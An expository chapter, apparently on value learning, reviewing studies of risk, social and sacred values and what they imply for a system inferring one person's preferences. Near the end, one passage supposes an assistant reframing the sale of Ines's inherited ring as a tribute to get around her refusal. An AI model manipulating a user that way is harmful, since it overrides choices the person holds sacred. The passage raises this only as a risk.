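Suppose a lottery ticket gives Ines a 50% chance of €10 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is €5. A researcher shows her a list with ten rows. In every row she picks either the ticket or a sure sum, which rises from €1 in the top row to €10 in the bottom one. She prefers the ticket to €3 but prefers €4 to the ticket. Her certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she finds exactly as good as the ticket, must lie somewhere between. The researcher records €3.50 and calculates

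risk aversion = (expected value − certainty equivalent) / expected value = (5 − 3.50) / 5 = 0.30

A score of zero means Ines is indifferent to risk, and a negative score means she likes it. At the end, the researcher draws a row at random and gives her what she chose in that row, so she has little reason to misreport.

A value learner could go further and fit a utility function. If the utility of a sum x is xᵃ, then 3.50ᵃ = 0.5 × 10ᵃ, which gives a = 0.66. An exponent below 1 means that each extra euro is worth less to her than the one before.

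Replacing the ticket with a payment at a later date turns the same list into a measure of patience. Researchers mostly use games to measure social preferences. In the dictator game, Ines decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the trust game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the experimenter doubles it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Researchers can also let Ines watch someone else's trust game and pay to punish one of the players. The answers are rates of substitution between safety and money, between money now and money later, or between her own money and someone else's.

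### From many measures to a few

Borg and Bardi computed the first principal component of people's value ratings. The full analysis looks for further components too:

1. Give every measure a variance of 1, and compute the correlations between them.
2. Find the weighted sum with the largest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.
3. Find the next largest among the sums that are uncorrelated with it, and repeat.
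4. Keep a component only if it captures more variance than the corresponding component in random data of the same size.
5. Rotate the components, so that each measure correlates strongly with as few of them as possible. This leaves the total variance they capture unchanged.

*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Four of the behaviours were giving in the dictator game, sending money in the trust game, returning money after receiving a little, and returning money after receiving a lot. The correlations between these four ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 and averaged 0.52. An equally weighted sum of the four therefore captures (1 + 3 × 0.52) / 4, or 64%, of their variance. If they were uncorrelated, it would capture 25%.

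Random error can hide such a component because it pulls correlations towards zero. Chapman and colleagues measured most of the behaviours twice, with slightly different questions, and used the agreement between the two versions to correct for error. For example, reliability was 0.70 for the price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and 0.64 for risk aversion calculated from certainty equivalents. The correlation between these two measures was −0.66 after correction and would have been about −0.44 without it.

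Error can also create correlations where none exist. Chapman and colleagues measured dislike of unknown odds as the value people put on a draw from an urn with a known mix of balls, minus the value they put on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix. They measured dislike of two-stage lotteries by subtracting the lottery's value from the value of the same known urn. A participant who accidentally overstated the known urn's value would therefore seem to dislike both alternatives. To avoid this, they used two versions of each measure and compared one version of the first measure with the other version of the second, so that no single mistake could affect both.

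### Six components

The analysis reduced the 21 behaviours to six components, which together explained 60% of the variance.

| Component | Behaviours that load heavily on it | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Giving, trusting, and returning money | 14% |
| Risk Aversion: WTA | Selling price of a lottery ticket, and certainty equivalents | 13% |
| Inequality Aversion/WTP | Buying price of a ticket, prize needed to give up a sure sum, and dislike of having more or less than others | 11% |
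| Overconfidence | Overrating one's score, one's rank and one's precision | 8% |
| Impulsivity | Punishing both the selfish and the trusting, and impatience | 8% |
| Uncertainty | Dislike of unknown odds and of two-stage lotteries | 7% |

Generosity looks the most useful to a learner. If Ines gives away a lot in the dictator game, she probably also trusts strangers with money. The correlation between the two is 0.60, so giving explains 36% of the variance in how much people entrust to strangers. But the learner could infer almost nothing from her giving about how much she minds having less than someone else, since that correlation was only −0.04.

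In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the overconfidence component belongs to the planner, which contains a person's biases, and not to the reward function, which contains their values. A learner that modeled Ines as overconfident could avoid inferring that she loves risk from a bet she wrongly expected to win. Impulsivity is harder to classify because impatience could be either a preference or a failure of self-control.

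The number of components depends partly on which rule the analyst uses to decide how many to keep. Another common rule gives eight instead of six, splitting overconfidence in two and separating returning money from giving and trusting. Including a near-copy of an existing risk question also moved the related component to first place. The variance a component explains therefore depends on how many similar questions the researchers included, so a learner shouldn't treat it as a measure of the component's importance in people's lives. Patience had only one measure, and the six components left 65% of its variance unexplained.

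### Where standard theories fail

*Econographics* found that people have two attitudes to ordinary gambles, whereas most theories of risk assume they have one. It compared willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest price at which someone would sell a lottery ticket they own, with willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would give for the same ticket. The correlation between the two prices was −0.11. It would be positive if both depended on how much a person likes gambles.

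The same split appears between similar tasks. For Ines's certainty equivalent, the researcher kept the ticket fixed and varied the money. The researcher could instead offer her a fixed €3.50 and ask how large the prize would have to be before she preferred a 50% chance of winning it. Her earlier answer implies a prize of €10. Yet risk aversion on a task of this second kind correlated at only 0.09 with risk aversion from certainty equivalents for gains. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people use whatever stays fixed as a reference point and judge the alternative against it, but add that the leading theories of reference points still predict the wrong relationships between the measures.

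The difference can have a large effect on predictions. On average, people wanted 91% of a ticket's expected value to sell it but would pay only 65% to buy it. For Ines's ticket, that would be €4.55 and €3.25. A learner that treated the selling price as the ticket's worth would estimate a = 0.88, and one that used the buying price would estimate a = 0.62. The first would value a 10% chance of €100 at about €7.30, and the second at about €2.40.

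Theories of social preferences did no better. A purely altruistic person never pays to punish anyone. Someone who dislikes inequality might punish a receiver who kept everything, but has no reason to punish the sender, who has already lost everything. Yet about a third of participants punished the sender. Nearly all of them also punished the receiver, and the two kinds of punishment correlated at 0.43. A learner with features only for altruism and equality would have to treat this pattern as noise.

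Theories of uncertainty usually separate known odds from unknown ones. A person can calculate the odds of a two-stage lottery, but dislike of these lotteries correlated at 0.47 with dislike of unknown odds and hardly at all with ordinary risk aversion. People may find the calculation hard and treat the odds as unknown. If so, a learner could mistake Ines's dislike of a complicated insurance policy for dislike of the risk itself.

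### A less tidy picture of biases

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman focused on biases, such as misjudging random sequences or making inconsistent choices. With Joanne Yoong, they looked for a common factor behind 17 of them in *The Quest for Parsimony in Behavioral Economics* and largely failed to find one. In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) corrected for measurement error using a second round of answers from 845 Americans, who repeated the survey about three years later. After the correction, the biases correlated positively, but the average correlation was only 0.13. An equally weighted sum of 17 measures with that average correlation captures about 18% of their variance, far below the 64% for the four measures of generosity.

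The correlation rose to 0.25 within groups of biases that theory already linked. Adding patience, risk aversion, cognitive skills and personality gave 29 measures, which reduced to eight factors. The four largest explained 45% of the variance. Stango and Zinman left cognitive skills and personality out of the factor analysis for the published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), and the remaining 20 measures reduced to four factors. These covered beliefs, decision quality, discounting of the future, and attitudes to risk. The factors for beliefs and decision quality correlated strongly with cognitive skills.

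The choice of measures explains much of the contrast with *Econographics*. Stango and Zinman did not measure social preferences, so they could not have found a generosity component. They also tried to cover many different biases, whereas *Econographics* included several closely related measures, such as returning money after receiving a little and after receiving a lot. Closely related measures correlate highly and produce clear components. Payment also differed, since all but one of Stango and Zinman's tasks used hypothetical stakes, although they cite evidence that this often makes little difference.

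The two corrections for error also remove different things. *Econographics* repeated its questions within one survey, so a mood that lasted an hour would count as part of a person's preferences. With three years between rounds, a mood counts as error, but so does any real change of preference in the meantime. A learner predicting how Ines will choose this afternoon might reasonably use the first correction, while the second is safer for a pension plan.

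### Asking people how much risk they take

Researchers can also ask people about their appetite for risk, or about risky things they have done. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared both kinds of question with behavioural tasks. In the study, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, such as how likely people thought they were to go white-water rafting. Eight covered reported activities, such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly for money, such as lotteries and pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

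Bagaïni and colleagues later made a similar comparison in their meta-analyses. The table gives the average correlations from both, before any correction for error.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reported activities with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
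| Measures of different kinds | 0.03 to 0.13 | About 0.1 or lower |

The correlation between behavioural tasks and reported activities is 0.03, so a learner that watched someone do one of these tasks would find out almost nothing about whether they smoked or gambled.

Frey and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model, in which each measure can depend on a general factor for appetite for risk and on narrower factors for areas such as health or investment. The model explained 31% of the variance, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was present in self-descriptions and reported activities but almost absent from the behavioural tasks. Tasks involving choices between lotteries did share one of the narrower factors, but that factor was unrelated to the general one.

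Measurement error explains only part of the gap. In a subsample of 109 people who repeated the measures after six months, the average correlation between the two occasions was 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Correcting for unreliability with these figures raises the correlation between self-descriptions and tasks from 0.06 to just 0.11. The reliabilities in Bagaïni and colleagues, 0.61 and 0.25, would raise a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.26. They found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11%, and whether they were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%.

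The case against the behavioural tasks is weaker than the table suggests. In the meta-analyses, their average correlation is 0.20 and their reliability is 0.25. Dividing the first by the second to correct for unreliability gives 0.80, so the tasks may largely measure the same thing, but with a lot of noise. Most of the tasks in the meta-analyses concerned money, whereas Frey and colleagues also included balloons and traffic. Corrections this large are fragile, and Frey and colleagues declined to build factors from their corrected correlations because some of the tasks were so unreliable.

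Self-descriptions and reported activities could agree partly because both are self-reports. Frey and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They point to research on impulsivity, in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. They suggest that people answer general questions by remembering episodes from their own lives, so one answer summarises many occasions, which a few minutes of lottery choices can't do.

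### When a good proxy misleads

If self-descriptions are cheap and fairly reliable, a learner might use them in place of paid choices. Economists often justify this substitution by showing that the two correlate, which they call experimental validation. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) shows why a correlation isn't enough.

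Suppose people's lottery choices depend on a taste for risk plus comfort with numbers, and their self-ratings depend on the same taste for risk plus a wish to seem bold. If the three influences are independent and equally variable, choices and self-ratings correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that income equals comfort with numbers minus the wish to seem bold. Income will then correlate at +0.5 with risk-taking in the lotteries and at −0.5 with self-rated risk-taking. A learner that used the self-ratings would wrongly predict that richer people are more cautious with lotteries. Even if choices and self-ratings correlated at 0.9, their correlations with income could still be about +0.22 and −0.22.

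Something like this seems to happen with real data. Chapman and colleagues combined eight datasets on risk, impatience, altruism, trust, reciprocity and punishment, with about 13,000 observations in all. In the American sample, where they could correct both kinds of measure for random error, no self-rating correlated with the matching paid choice above about 0.35. For four of the six preferences, the self-rating correlated more strongly with a paid choice meant to measure something else. For example, people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks predicted their lottery choices less well than they predicted how much people gave to a stranger. When the researchers ranked American states by self-ratings and by paid choices, the two rankings were practically unrelated.

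The wording of the questions accounts for some of this. People rated their impatience by answering whether they tended to postpone things they would do better to finish right away, which is a question about procrastination. Someone could put off the washing-up for days and still be willing to wait a year for a larger payment. People with lower cognitive ability also chose 0, 5 or 10 on the eleven-point scale more often, which could create links with income or education unrelated to preferences.

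Chapman and colleagues treat paid choices as the standard, as is usual in this literature. The results on risk are a reason to question this, because self-descriptions were more stable than paid choices and agreed better with what people reported doing. A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which of them is wrong. Ines's lottery choices are the better evidence if a learner has to choose between lotteries for her, but it should ask her if it has to predict whether she will go white-water rafting.

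### Preferences made on the spot

The gap between buying and selling prices resembles a much older puzzle. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Suppose Ines chooses a 90% chance of €10 over a 20% chance of €50, but the lowest price she would accept is €8 for the safer bet and €11 for the long shot. Her prices imply that she values the long shot more, which contradicts her choice. This pattern is called a preference reversal, and it was much more common than the opposite one, in which people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet.

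Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the preference reversal by the different ways people price bets and choose between them. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one tend to start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. From results like these, Slovic and others developed the view that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of looking up a value they already hold. Frey and colleagues offer this as one reason why behavioural tasks agree so poorly with one another, since each task has its own instructions and cues.

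The evidence doesn't support the most extreme form of the view, which would make value learning pointless because there would be nothing to learn until someone asked. The general factor for risk had a correlation of 0.85 between the two occasions six months apart, which would be very hard to explain if people made up their appetite for risk each time. The components in *Econographics* also connect choices in quite different games. People seem to have some stable dispositions before they are asked, and the question then affects how they apply them.

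Defenders of formal models can reply that a model can include both noise and context. Noise alone can explain some reversals. If Ines slightly prefers the safer bet but answers carelessly, she will sometimes give the long shot a higher price, and more often if naming prices is harder than choosing. But ordinary random error can only push her answers towards an even split between the two bets, not past it. If she nearly always chooses the safer bet and nearly always puts a higher price on the long shot, the learner needs to let her weights depend on the question.

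A simple model does this by scoring a bet with probability p of winning x as

score = w(chance) × log p + w(prize) × log x

The safer of these two bets has the higher score whenever w(chance) is more than 1.07 times w(prize). A ratio of 1.3 when she chooses and 0.8 when she names prices would reproduce both of her answers, but no single ratio can, however much data the learner has.

A model with separate weights for every question could fit any behaviour but would predict nothing about a new question. The extra weights are worth including only if they follow a pattern that also holds for bets the learner has not yet seen. For example, prizes might count for more whenever the answer is an amount of money.

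### Building the question into the model

A learner can represent the effect of the question by splitting each value weight into parts:

weight(person, method) = general level(person) + shift(method) + deviation(person, method)

The shift is the same for everyone. People ask more for a ticket than they would pay for it, and a learner can correct for the average difference once it has data from enough buyers and sellers. Individual deviations from this shift are harder to correct because they change how people rank relative to one another. Ines may be bolder than most people when she sells and more cautious than most when she buys, and applying the same correction to everyone won't fix that.

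The correlation between two methods shows how well a learner can predict the result of one from the other. If the learner standardises the weights from both methods and uses one as its estimate of the other, its average squared error is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the weights across people after random error is removed. If it guesses the population average instead, the error is 1. Treating the methods as interchangeable therefore beats guessing the average only when ρ is above 0.5.

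For two prices with a correlation of −0.11, the error would be 2.22, more than twice what it would be if the learner had never observed Ines. The learner would also become more confident with every sale it observed. A learner given the correlation would instead estimate her standardised buying price as −0.11 times her standardised selling price. That leaves an error of about 0.99, and the learner's remaining uncertainty would show that it still needed to find out how she buys.

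A learner's data should therefore include how each answer came about, for example whether the person chose, named a price or rated themselves, what they already owned, and whether money was at stake. Developers also need some people to answer in several ways, because otherwise they can't estimate the deviations. The same applies to comparisons and ratings of an AI system's outputs, because they are different methods too.

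Knowing how the method affects Ines's answers doesn't tell us which answer expresses what she really wants, but sometimes a system doesn't have to decide. For example, if she wouldn't sell her lottery ticket for less than €4.55 and wouldn't pay more than €3.25 for another, an assistant acting for her should neither buy nor sell at €4.

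## Whether value ratings predict what people do

Building a value learner's prior from Schwartz's questionnaires means assuming that people who rate a value highly also act on it more. They do, but usually only slightly, and for some values hardly at all. The conflicts in the value circle also appear in people's reports of their own behavior, but it is harder to show that caring about one value makes people act less on the opposing value.

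### Ratings and everyday behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's ratings of the ten values with how often they did things that typically express each one. Observing customs on holidays counted towards Tradition, for example, and doing unconventional things counted towards Stimulation. Participants and people who knew them both reported on the behaviour. Ratings of Stimulation and Tradition correlated strongly with the matching behaviour. The correlations were moderate for Hedonism, Power, Universalism and Self-Direction, and only marginal for Security, Conformity, Achievement and Benevolence. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Representations of Values and Behaviors*, add that people who rated Conformity highly reported more traditional behaviour but not more conforming behaviour.

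*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that correlations between values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate across the wider literature, which by a common convention means about 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how much such correlations help a learner predict behaviour, assuming that values and behaviour are both normally distributed. Without any information about the person, the figure in the last column would be 50%.

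| Correlation | Variance in behaviour explained | Chance that someone above average on the value is above average on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 (moderate) | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 (strong) | 25% | 67% |

Single acts are harder to predict than habits. If a value rating correlates at 0.1 with each act that expresses the value, and those acts correlate at 0.1 with one another, the rating will correlate at 0.29 with the average of 50 acts. So a rating can be of some use for predicting how a person will spend the year even if it is nearly useless for predicting what they will do this afternoon.

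Benevolence predicts little even though people almost everywhere rank it first. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide the connection, because most people help their friends whether or not they care much about Benevolence. Suppose that people who value it highly help a friend move house 95% of the time, and everyone else does so 85% of the time. If Ines helps, the learner gets hardly any evidence about her values, because helping favours a high weight on Benevolence by only 1.12 to 1. If she refuses, that favours a low weight by 3 to 1. A learner should therefore treat breaking a norm as stronger evidence of a person's values than following it.

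In a large and varied sample, Lee and colleagues found that values correlated more strongly with self-reported behaviour among people who considered those values more important. They used quantile correlations, which measure how closely two things go together at a chosen point in the distribution instead of averaging over everyone. The same pattern held for behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as the share of spending that went on clothes and shoes.

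A floor effect could explain part of this pattern, since people who never go to church can't go less often, however little they care about Tradition. Whatever the cause, a learner predicting behaviour should expect a difference between two high ratings to matter more than an equal difference between two low ones. A model with a single slope for everyone would underestimate the effect of differences among high ratings and overestimate it among low ones.

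Most of this evidence comes from people's reports of their own behavior. Someone who likes to think of themselves as adventurous may exaggerate both how much they value Stimulation and how often they take risks, which would inflate the correlation. Reports by other people reduce this problem, although friends may rely on what the person has told them.

People also lose sight of their values in daily life, so a gap between ratings and behavior doesn't always mean the ratings are wrong. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes an experiment in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day either in the distant future or a few weeks away. Those who imagined the distant future then lived more in line with their values. A learner that inferred Ines's values only from weeks when she was distracted would underestimate how much they matter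 to her.

### One act, several values

The European Social Survey gives churchgoing as an example of an act that involves many values at once. Churchgoing may promote Tradition, Conformity, Security and Benevolence, at the expense of Hedonism, Self-Direction and Stimulation. Suppose these seven values fully determined how often people went to church, counted equally, and were uncorrelated with one another. Each value's correlation with churchgoing would then be 1/√7, or about 0.38, in absolute value, and each would explain only 14% of the variance. Values can therefore have a large combined influence on an act even when each one correlates only weakly with it. This is somewhat encouraging for value learning, because a learner uses the weights on all the values at once.

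It also means that a learner can't identify the separate weights from one kind of act. If Ines has a weight of 2 on Tradition and 1 on Hedonism, and her neighbour has weights of 1 and 0, those values give them the same reasons to go to church. The learner would have to watch them do something else, such as choose a holiday, to tell them apart.

People may also do the same thing for opposite reasons. Coelho and colleagues note that one person may see giving to charity as a matter of social justice and another as a way to gain recognition. If the two kinds of donor are equally common, the correlation between giving and either value could be close to zero, even though both donors are acting on their values. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, call such behaviour value-ambivalent, a term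 from earlier work on prosocial behaviour.

Coelho and colleagues asked 367 British people to judge how similar 40 behaviours were to values or to each other. The resulting map roughly matched Schwartz's circle, but many behaviours expressed several values, and those meant to express self-enhancement were widely scattered. In a pilot study, people had suggested children eating healthy food at home as an example of Conformity, but a second group judged it only 35% related to that value. A designer who assigned one value to each behaviour would make many such mistakes.

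### Whether opposite values pull against each other

In a Russian study, *Values and behavior*, Schwartz and Butenko (2014) compared the nineteen narrower values with behaviours chosen to express them. Eighteen of the values each correlated more positively with the behaviour chosen to express it than with any other, and all nineteen correlated negatively with behaviours that express opposing values. Schwartz and others followed this with a four-country study in 2017. As Skimina and colleagues summarise it, values on one side of the circle promote a behaviour and those on the opposite side inhibit it, so behaviour results from a tradeoff between them.

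The correlations alone don't show that a value inhibits a behaviour. Suppose that how often people do risky sports depends on Stimulation, with a correlation of 0.4, and that Conformity has no influence on it. If people's centred ratings of Stimulation and Conformity correlate at −0.52, as opposite values did in the earlier example, Conformity will still correlate with risky sports at −0.52 × 0.4, or about −0.21. But if a learner already had Ines's weight on Stimulation, adding her weight on Conformity wouldn't improve its predictions of how often she does risky sports. To show that Conformity inhibits risky sports, researchers need evidence that, among people who value Stimulation equally, those who value Conformity more do risky sports less often.

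Choosing the behaviours in advance also makes the pattern look tidier, because researchers pick acts they expect to express mainly one value. Skimina and colleagues instead asked 703 people how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, taken from an inventory that wasn't designed with values in mind. In a second study, they prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week to write down what they had been doing and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. Both studies found meaningful links between values and behaviour.

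The links in the first study are probably somewhat weaker than they look, because the researchers discuss the ten acts that correlated most highly with each value. Even if values were unrelated to behaviour, the ten highest of 209 correlations would average about 0.08 in a sample of that size. In the second study, people reported their motives together with their actions, so they may have chosen motives that justified the actions.

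The second study, by Skimina and colleagues, also separates value traits, which are what a person considers important in general, from value states, which are what matters to them during a particular act. This distinction matters for a learner's prior. Schwartz's theory implies that one act can't promote opposite values, but it allows a person to hold both and act on them at different times. Ines might go climbing at weekends and pay into a pension every month. Stimulation and Security conflict when she decides whether to climb in bad weather, but this doesn't imply that people who give one a high weight tend to give the other a low one.

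Situations can also change how important a value seems. In *Stable or dynamic value importance?*, Howes and Gifford (2009) presented 276 residents with a realistic environmental issue in which values conflicted. The residents' judgements of a value's importance varied with the situation, and the amount of variation depended on how strongly they had endorsed that value beforehand. A learner could allow for this by adjusting a person's general weight on a value for each situation, as it would for different ways of asking a question.

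### Changing a value to see what else moves

Experiments can test the conflict more directly by raising the importance of one value and measuring the others. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that Gregory Maio and colleagues published in 2009. Participants ranked their values and then saw a made-up average ranking from their peers, which put one of the four groups of values (the target values) at the top. They compared the two rankings, read a short essay about the target values, and wrote about why their peers might think highly of them. The target values rose in importance and the opposite ones fell.

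The circle predicts this result, which concerns changes within people that correlations across people can't show. But participants who have just read an essay praising helpfulness may rate that value higher to please the researcher. A ranking also forces some values down whenever others go up, so the result supports the circle only to the extent that opposite values fell more than the rest.

Behaviour is harder to adjust to please a researcher. In a later experiment in the same 2009 paper, reminders of achievement led people to do better at puzzles and help the experimenter less, while reminders of benevolence had the reverse effect. Russo and colleagues also report that students were more likely to cooperate in a game after researchers drew their attention to self-transcendence instead of self-enhancement. Evidence of such opposed effects on behaviour would be useful for value learning.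 However, many findings from experiments with such reminders have failed to replicate, so a designer should wait for larger studies before using numbers from these experiments in a prior.

Whether a value affects behaviour may also depend on which examples come to mind. Coelho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read stories about violations of equality. Those who read about discrimination against women then discriminated less in an experimental task, while those who read about discrimination against left-handed people behaved no differently from a control group. A learner with one feature for "equality" would miss this difference.

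Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 articles reporting 25 experiments. The samples ranged from 4 to 276 people, mostly women and undergraduates. More than half of the experiments tried to raise only self-transcendence, and seven experiments had no baseline measure of values. The review also excluded unpublished work, which is more likely to include failed attempts.

Only two of the experiments tested whether a change lasted for weeks. One used a half-hour programme in which participants read about the benefits of helping others, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others to do the same. Self-transcendence was 0.43 standard deviations higher four weeks later. If that result holds up, a half-hour programme could make the weights a system learned from someone's earlier choices out of date.

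Other results vary in how well they fit the circle. After watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, in which a young man gives up his possessions and travels into the wilderness, viewers rated Stimulation, Self-Direction and Universalism higher and conservation values lower, which is consistent with the theory. But among four people who spent 180 days in a simulated space habitat, Benevolence rose while Universalism fell, although the two are neighbours on the circle. Four people are far too few to provide much evidence for or against the circle.

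*Social values as arguments* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people believe that pursuing one value promotes another. Sixty students used a ten-point scale to rate arguments, such as the argument that helpfulness should be encouraged because it leads to true friendship. Arguments linking similar values scored 6.48 on average, those linking unrelated values 6.02, and those linking opposing values 5.75. The difference between similar and unrelated values was statistically significant, but the difference between unrelated and opposing values was not. So the students recognised that some values support each other, but this experiment gives little evidence that they saw opposing values as conflicting.

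### Forcing a choice between values

Best-worst scaling makes people choose between values, so they can't rate every value as important. Lee, Soutar and Louviere proposed it in 2008 as an alternative to Schwartz's questionnaire. Respondents see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important, then do the same with other sets. A respondent who does this with four values settles five of the six possible comparisons between them.

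A standard model for the answers is the logistic choice model from value learning, applied to pairs of values. If u is the importance of a value to the respondent, then

P(best = i, worst = j) = exp(uᵢ − uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ − uₗ)

where the sum covers every possible pair of a best and a different worst value. Suppose Ines has u = 1 for Benevolence, 0 for Stimulation and −1 for Power. The model gives a 54% chance that she picks Benevolence as best and Power as worst, compared with 17% if she chose at random.

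Adding 2 to all three numbers would leave the 54% unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Best-worst scaling therefore removes both any habit of rating everything highly and any real tendency to care more about all ten values. Simple scores, calculated by subtracting how often someone picks a value as worst from how often they pick it as best, also remove both, because the ten scores always add up to zero.

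Forced choice should therefore affect the circle much as centring does, making opposite values look more opposed than they do in raw ratings. Researchers can compare raw and centred results when they have ratings, but not when they have only forced choices, which don't record how important each value is on its own.

Researchers can't recover that level from the size of the differences either, because stronger values and more careful answers have the same effect in the logistic model. To do that, they would have to add something from outside the list to the choices, such as an hour of sleep a week.

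The numbers are not value weights either, because Ines chooses between "Benevolence" and "Power" as principles, without being told how much of each is at stake. She may always pick Benevolence and still accept a large promotion that leaves her slightly less time for her friends.

### Tradeoffs people refuse to make

All these choice models imply that a large enough amount of one good will make up for the loss of another. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied cases in which people reject the exchange altogether. They use the term "taboo tradeoff" for having to weigh a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money. *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and exchanges. Sacred values need not be religious, since people can treat a national flag this way.

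In one of Tetlock's scenarios, a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a child's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the other needs, but they also disapproved if he saved the child after thinking about it for a long time. This complicates the suggestion by Tan and colleagues that a learner should trust slow decisions more than quick ones, because someone may refuse an offer at once if they consider it wrong even to think about it.

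Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with people who had a stake in a real dispute: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They counted participants as moral absolutists if they opposed a compromise however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, who would never give up any of the land. Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For settlers, one set of deals was as follows:

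- Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank.
- Israel would do the same, and the United States would pay it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Israel would do the same, and the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Adding benefits such as money to hypothetical deals reduced opposition among settlers and students who weren't absolutists. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violent resistance. The study measured only feelings and opinions, so it doesn't show that anyone would have acted violently. But the results count against the view that absolutists are merely holding out for a better offer, since a better offer should have pleased them.

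A weighted sum can go badly wrong with such a pattern. Suppose a dealer wants to buy a ring that Ines inherited from her grandmother and would never sell. If he offers €500, there is an 80% chance that she will keep talking to him. If he offers €5,000, she is more offended and the chance is 40%. A learner whose only relevant feature is the amount of money will fit a weight of about −0.4 per €1,000. It will then predict only a 12% chance that Ines would take a job paying €5,000 more than an otherwise identical one.

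If the designer forces the weight on money to be positive, the learner will instead raise its estimate of the ring's price after each refusal, as in the earlier example of pork, and advise the dealer to offer more. An infinite weight on the ring is no better, because any small risk of losing the ring would then be infinitely bad and Ines should never wear it outdoors. The learner also couldn't compare the ring with anything else she held sacred, although Ginges and colleagues point out that people do weigh sacred values against each other.

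As with pork, either a rule that excludes such exchanges or a separate feature for money offered for the ring would fix the example. The experiments show that the same billion dollars can make a deal more or less acceptable, depending on what the money is meant to buy.

### When refusals soften

Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with American students, found that people often compromised on supposedly sacred values without much difficulty. Some researchers concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people will find a way to compromise once refusing has serious enough consequences. Ginges and colleagues reply that those studies used unrealistic scenarios about matters not central to the participants' lives.

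Even in the real dispute, the absolutists responded to how a deal was framed. They opposed it less when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Among the students, this roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, so a rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 11%. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, which suggests they were responding to the gesture rather than to a better chance of peace. Ginges and colleagues also quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that an Israeli apology for 1948 would make it possible to talk about negotiating the right of return. His remark fits the survey results, though political leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide what they would accept.

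Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, argue from such surveys and from interviews with leaders that reframing can help resolve conflicts of this kind. Later work still distinguishes reframing from offering payment, and *What Sustains Wars* (2025) warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could well backfire. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) reports that supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba had less activity in a brain region involved in deliberate control when they made decisions about sacred values. The researchers take this as a sign that the supporters were weighing costs and benefits less, although activity in one region is weak evidence about how someone is reasoning.

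For a learner, this means a refusal applies to an exchange under a particular description. Ines may refuse to sell the ring for €5,000 but gladly give it to her niece or lend it to a museum that displays her grandmother's name beside it. A learner that recorded only whether she kept the ring would treat these decisions as inconsistent. It would also need to record what she gave the ring up for and to whom.

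The same knowledge could help a system get around refusals that people would want it to respect. An assistant could use Ines's love for her grandmother's memory to present selling the ring as a tribute, even though the ring would still be sold. If she has asked it to sell some of her belongings, it should leave the ring out unless she brings it up herself.

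## Repeated measurement and twin studies

Three years after Ines refused to sell the ring, her assistant must decide how much to rely on that refusal. Psychologists study how long values last by giving the same people the same questionnaire repeatedly, in some panels for more than a decade. People's earlier and later answers usually agree only moderately, but much of the disagreement is measurement error. A learner that treated all of it as change in values would discard a lot of good evidence.

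### Four kinds of stability

A claim that values are stable can mean any of four things:

- The average importance of a value in a group stays the same (mean-level stability).
- People keep their positions relative to one another on a value (rank-order stability).
- Each person keeps the same ranking of their own values (profile stability).
- The values keep the same relations to one another, so they form the same circle each time (structural stability).

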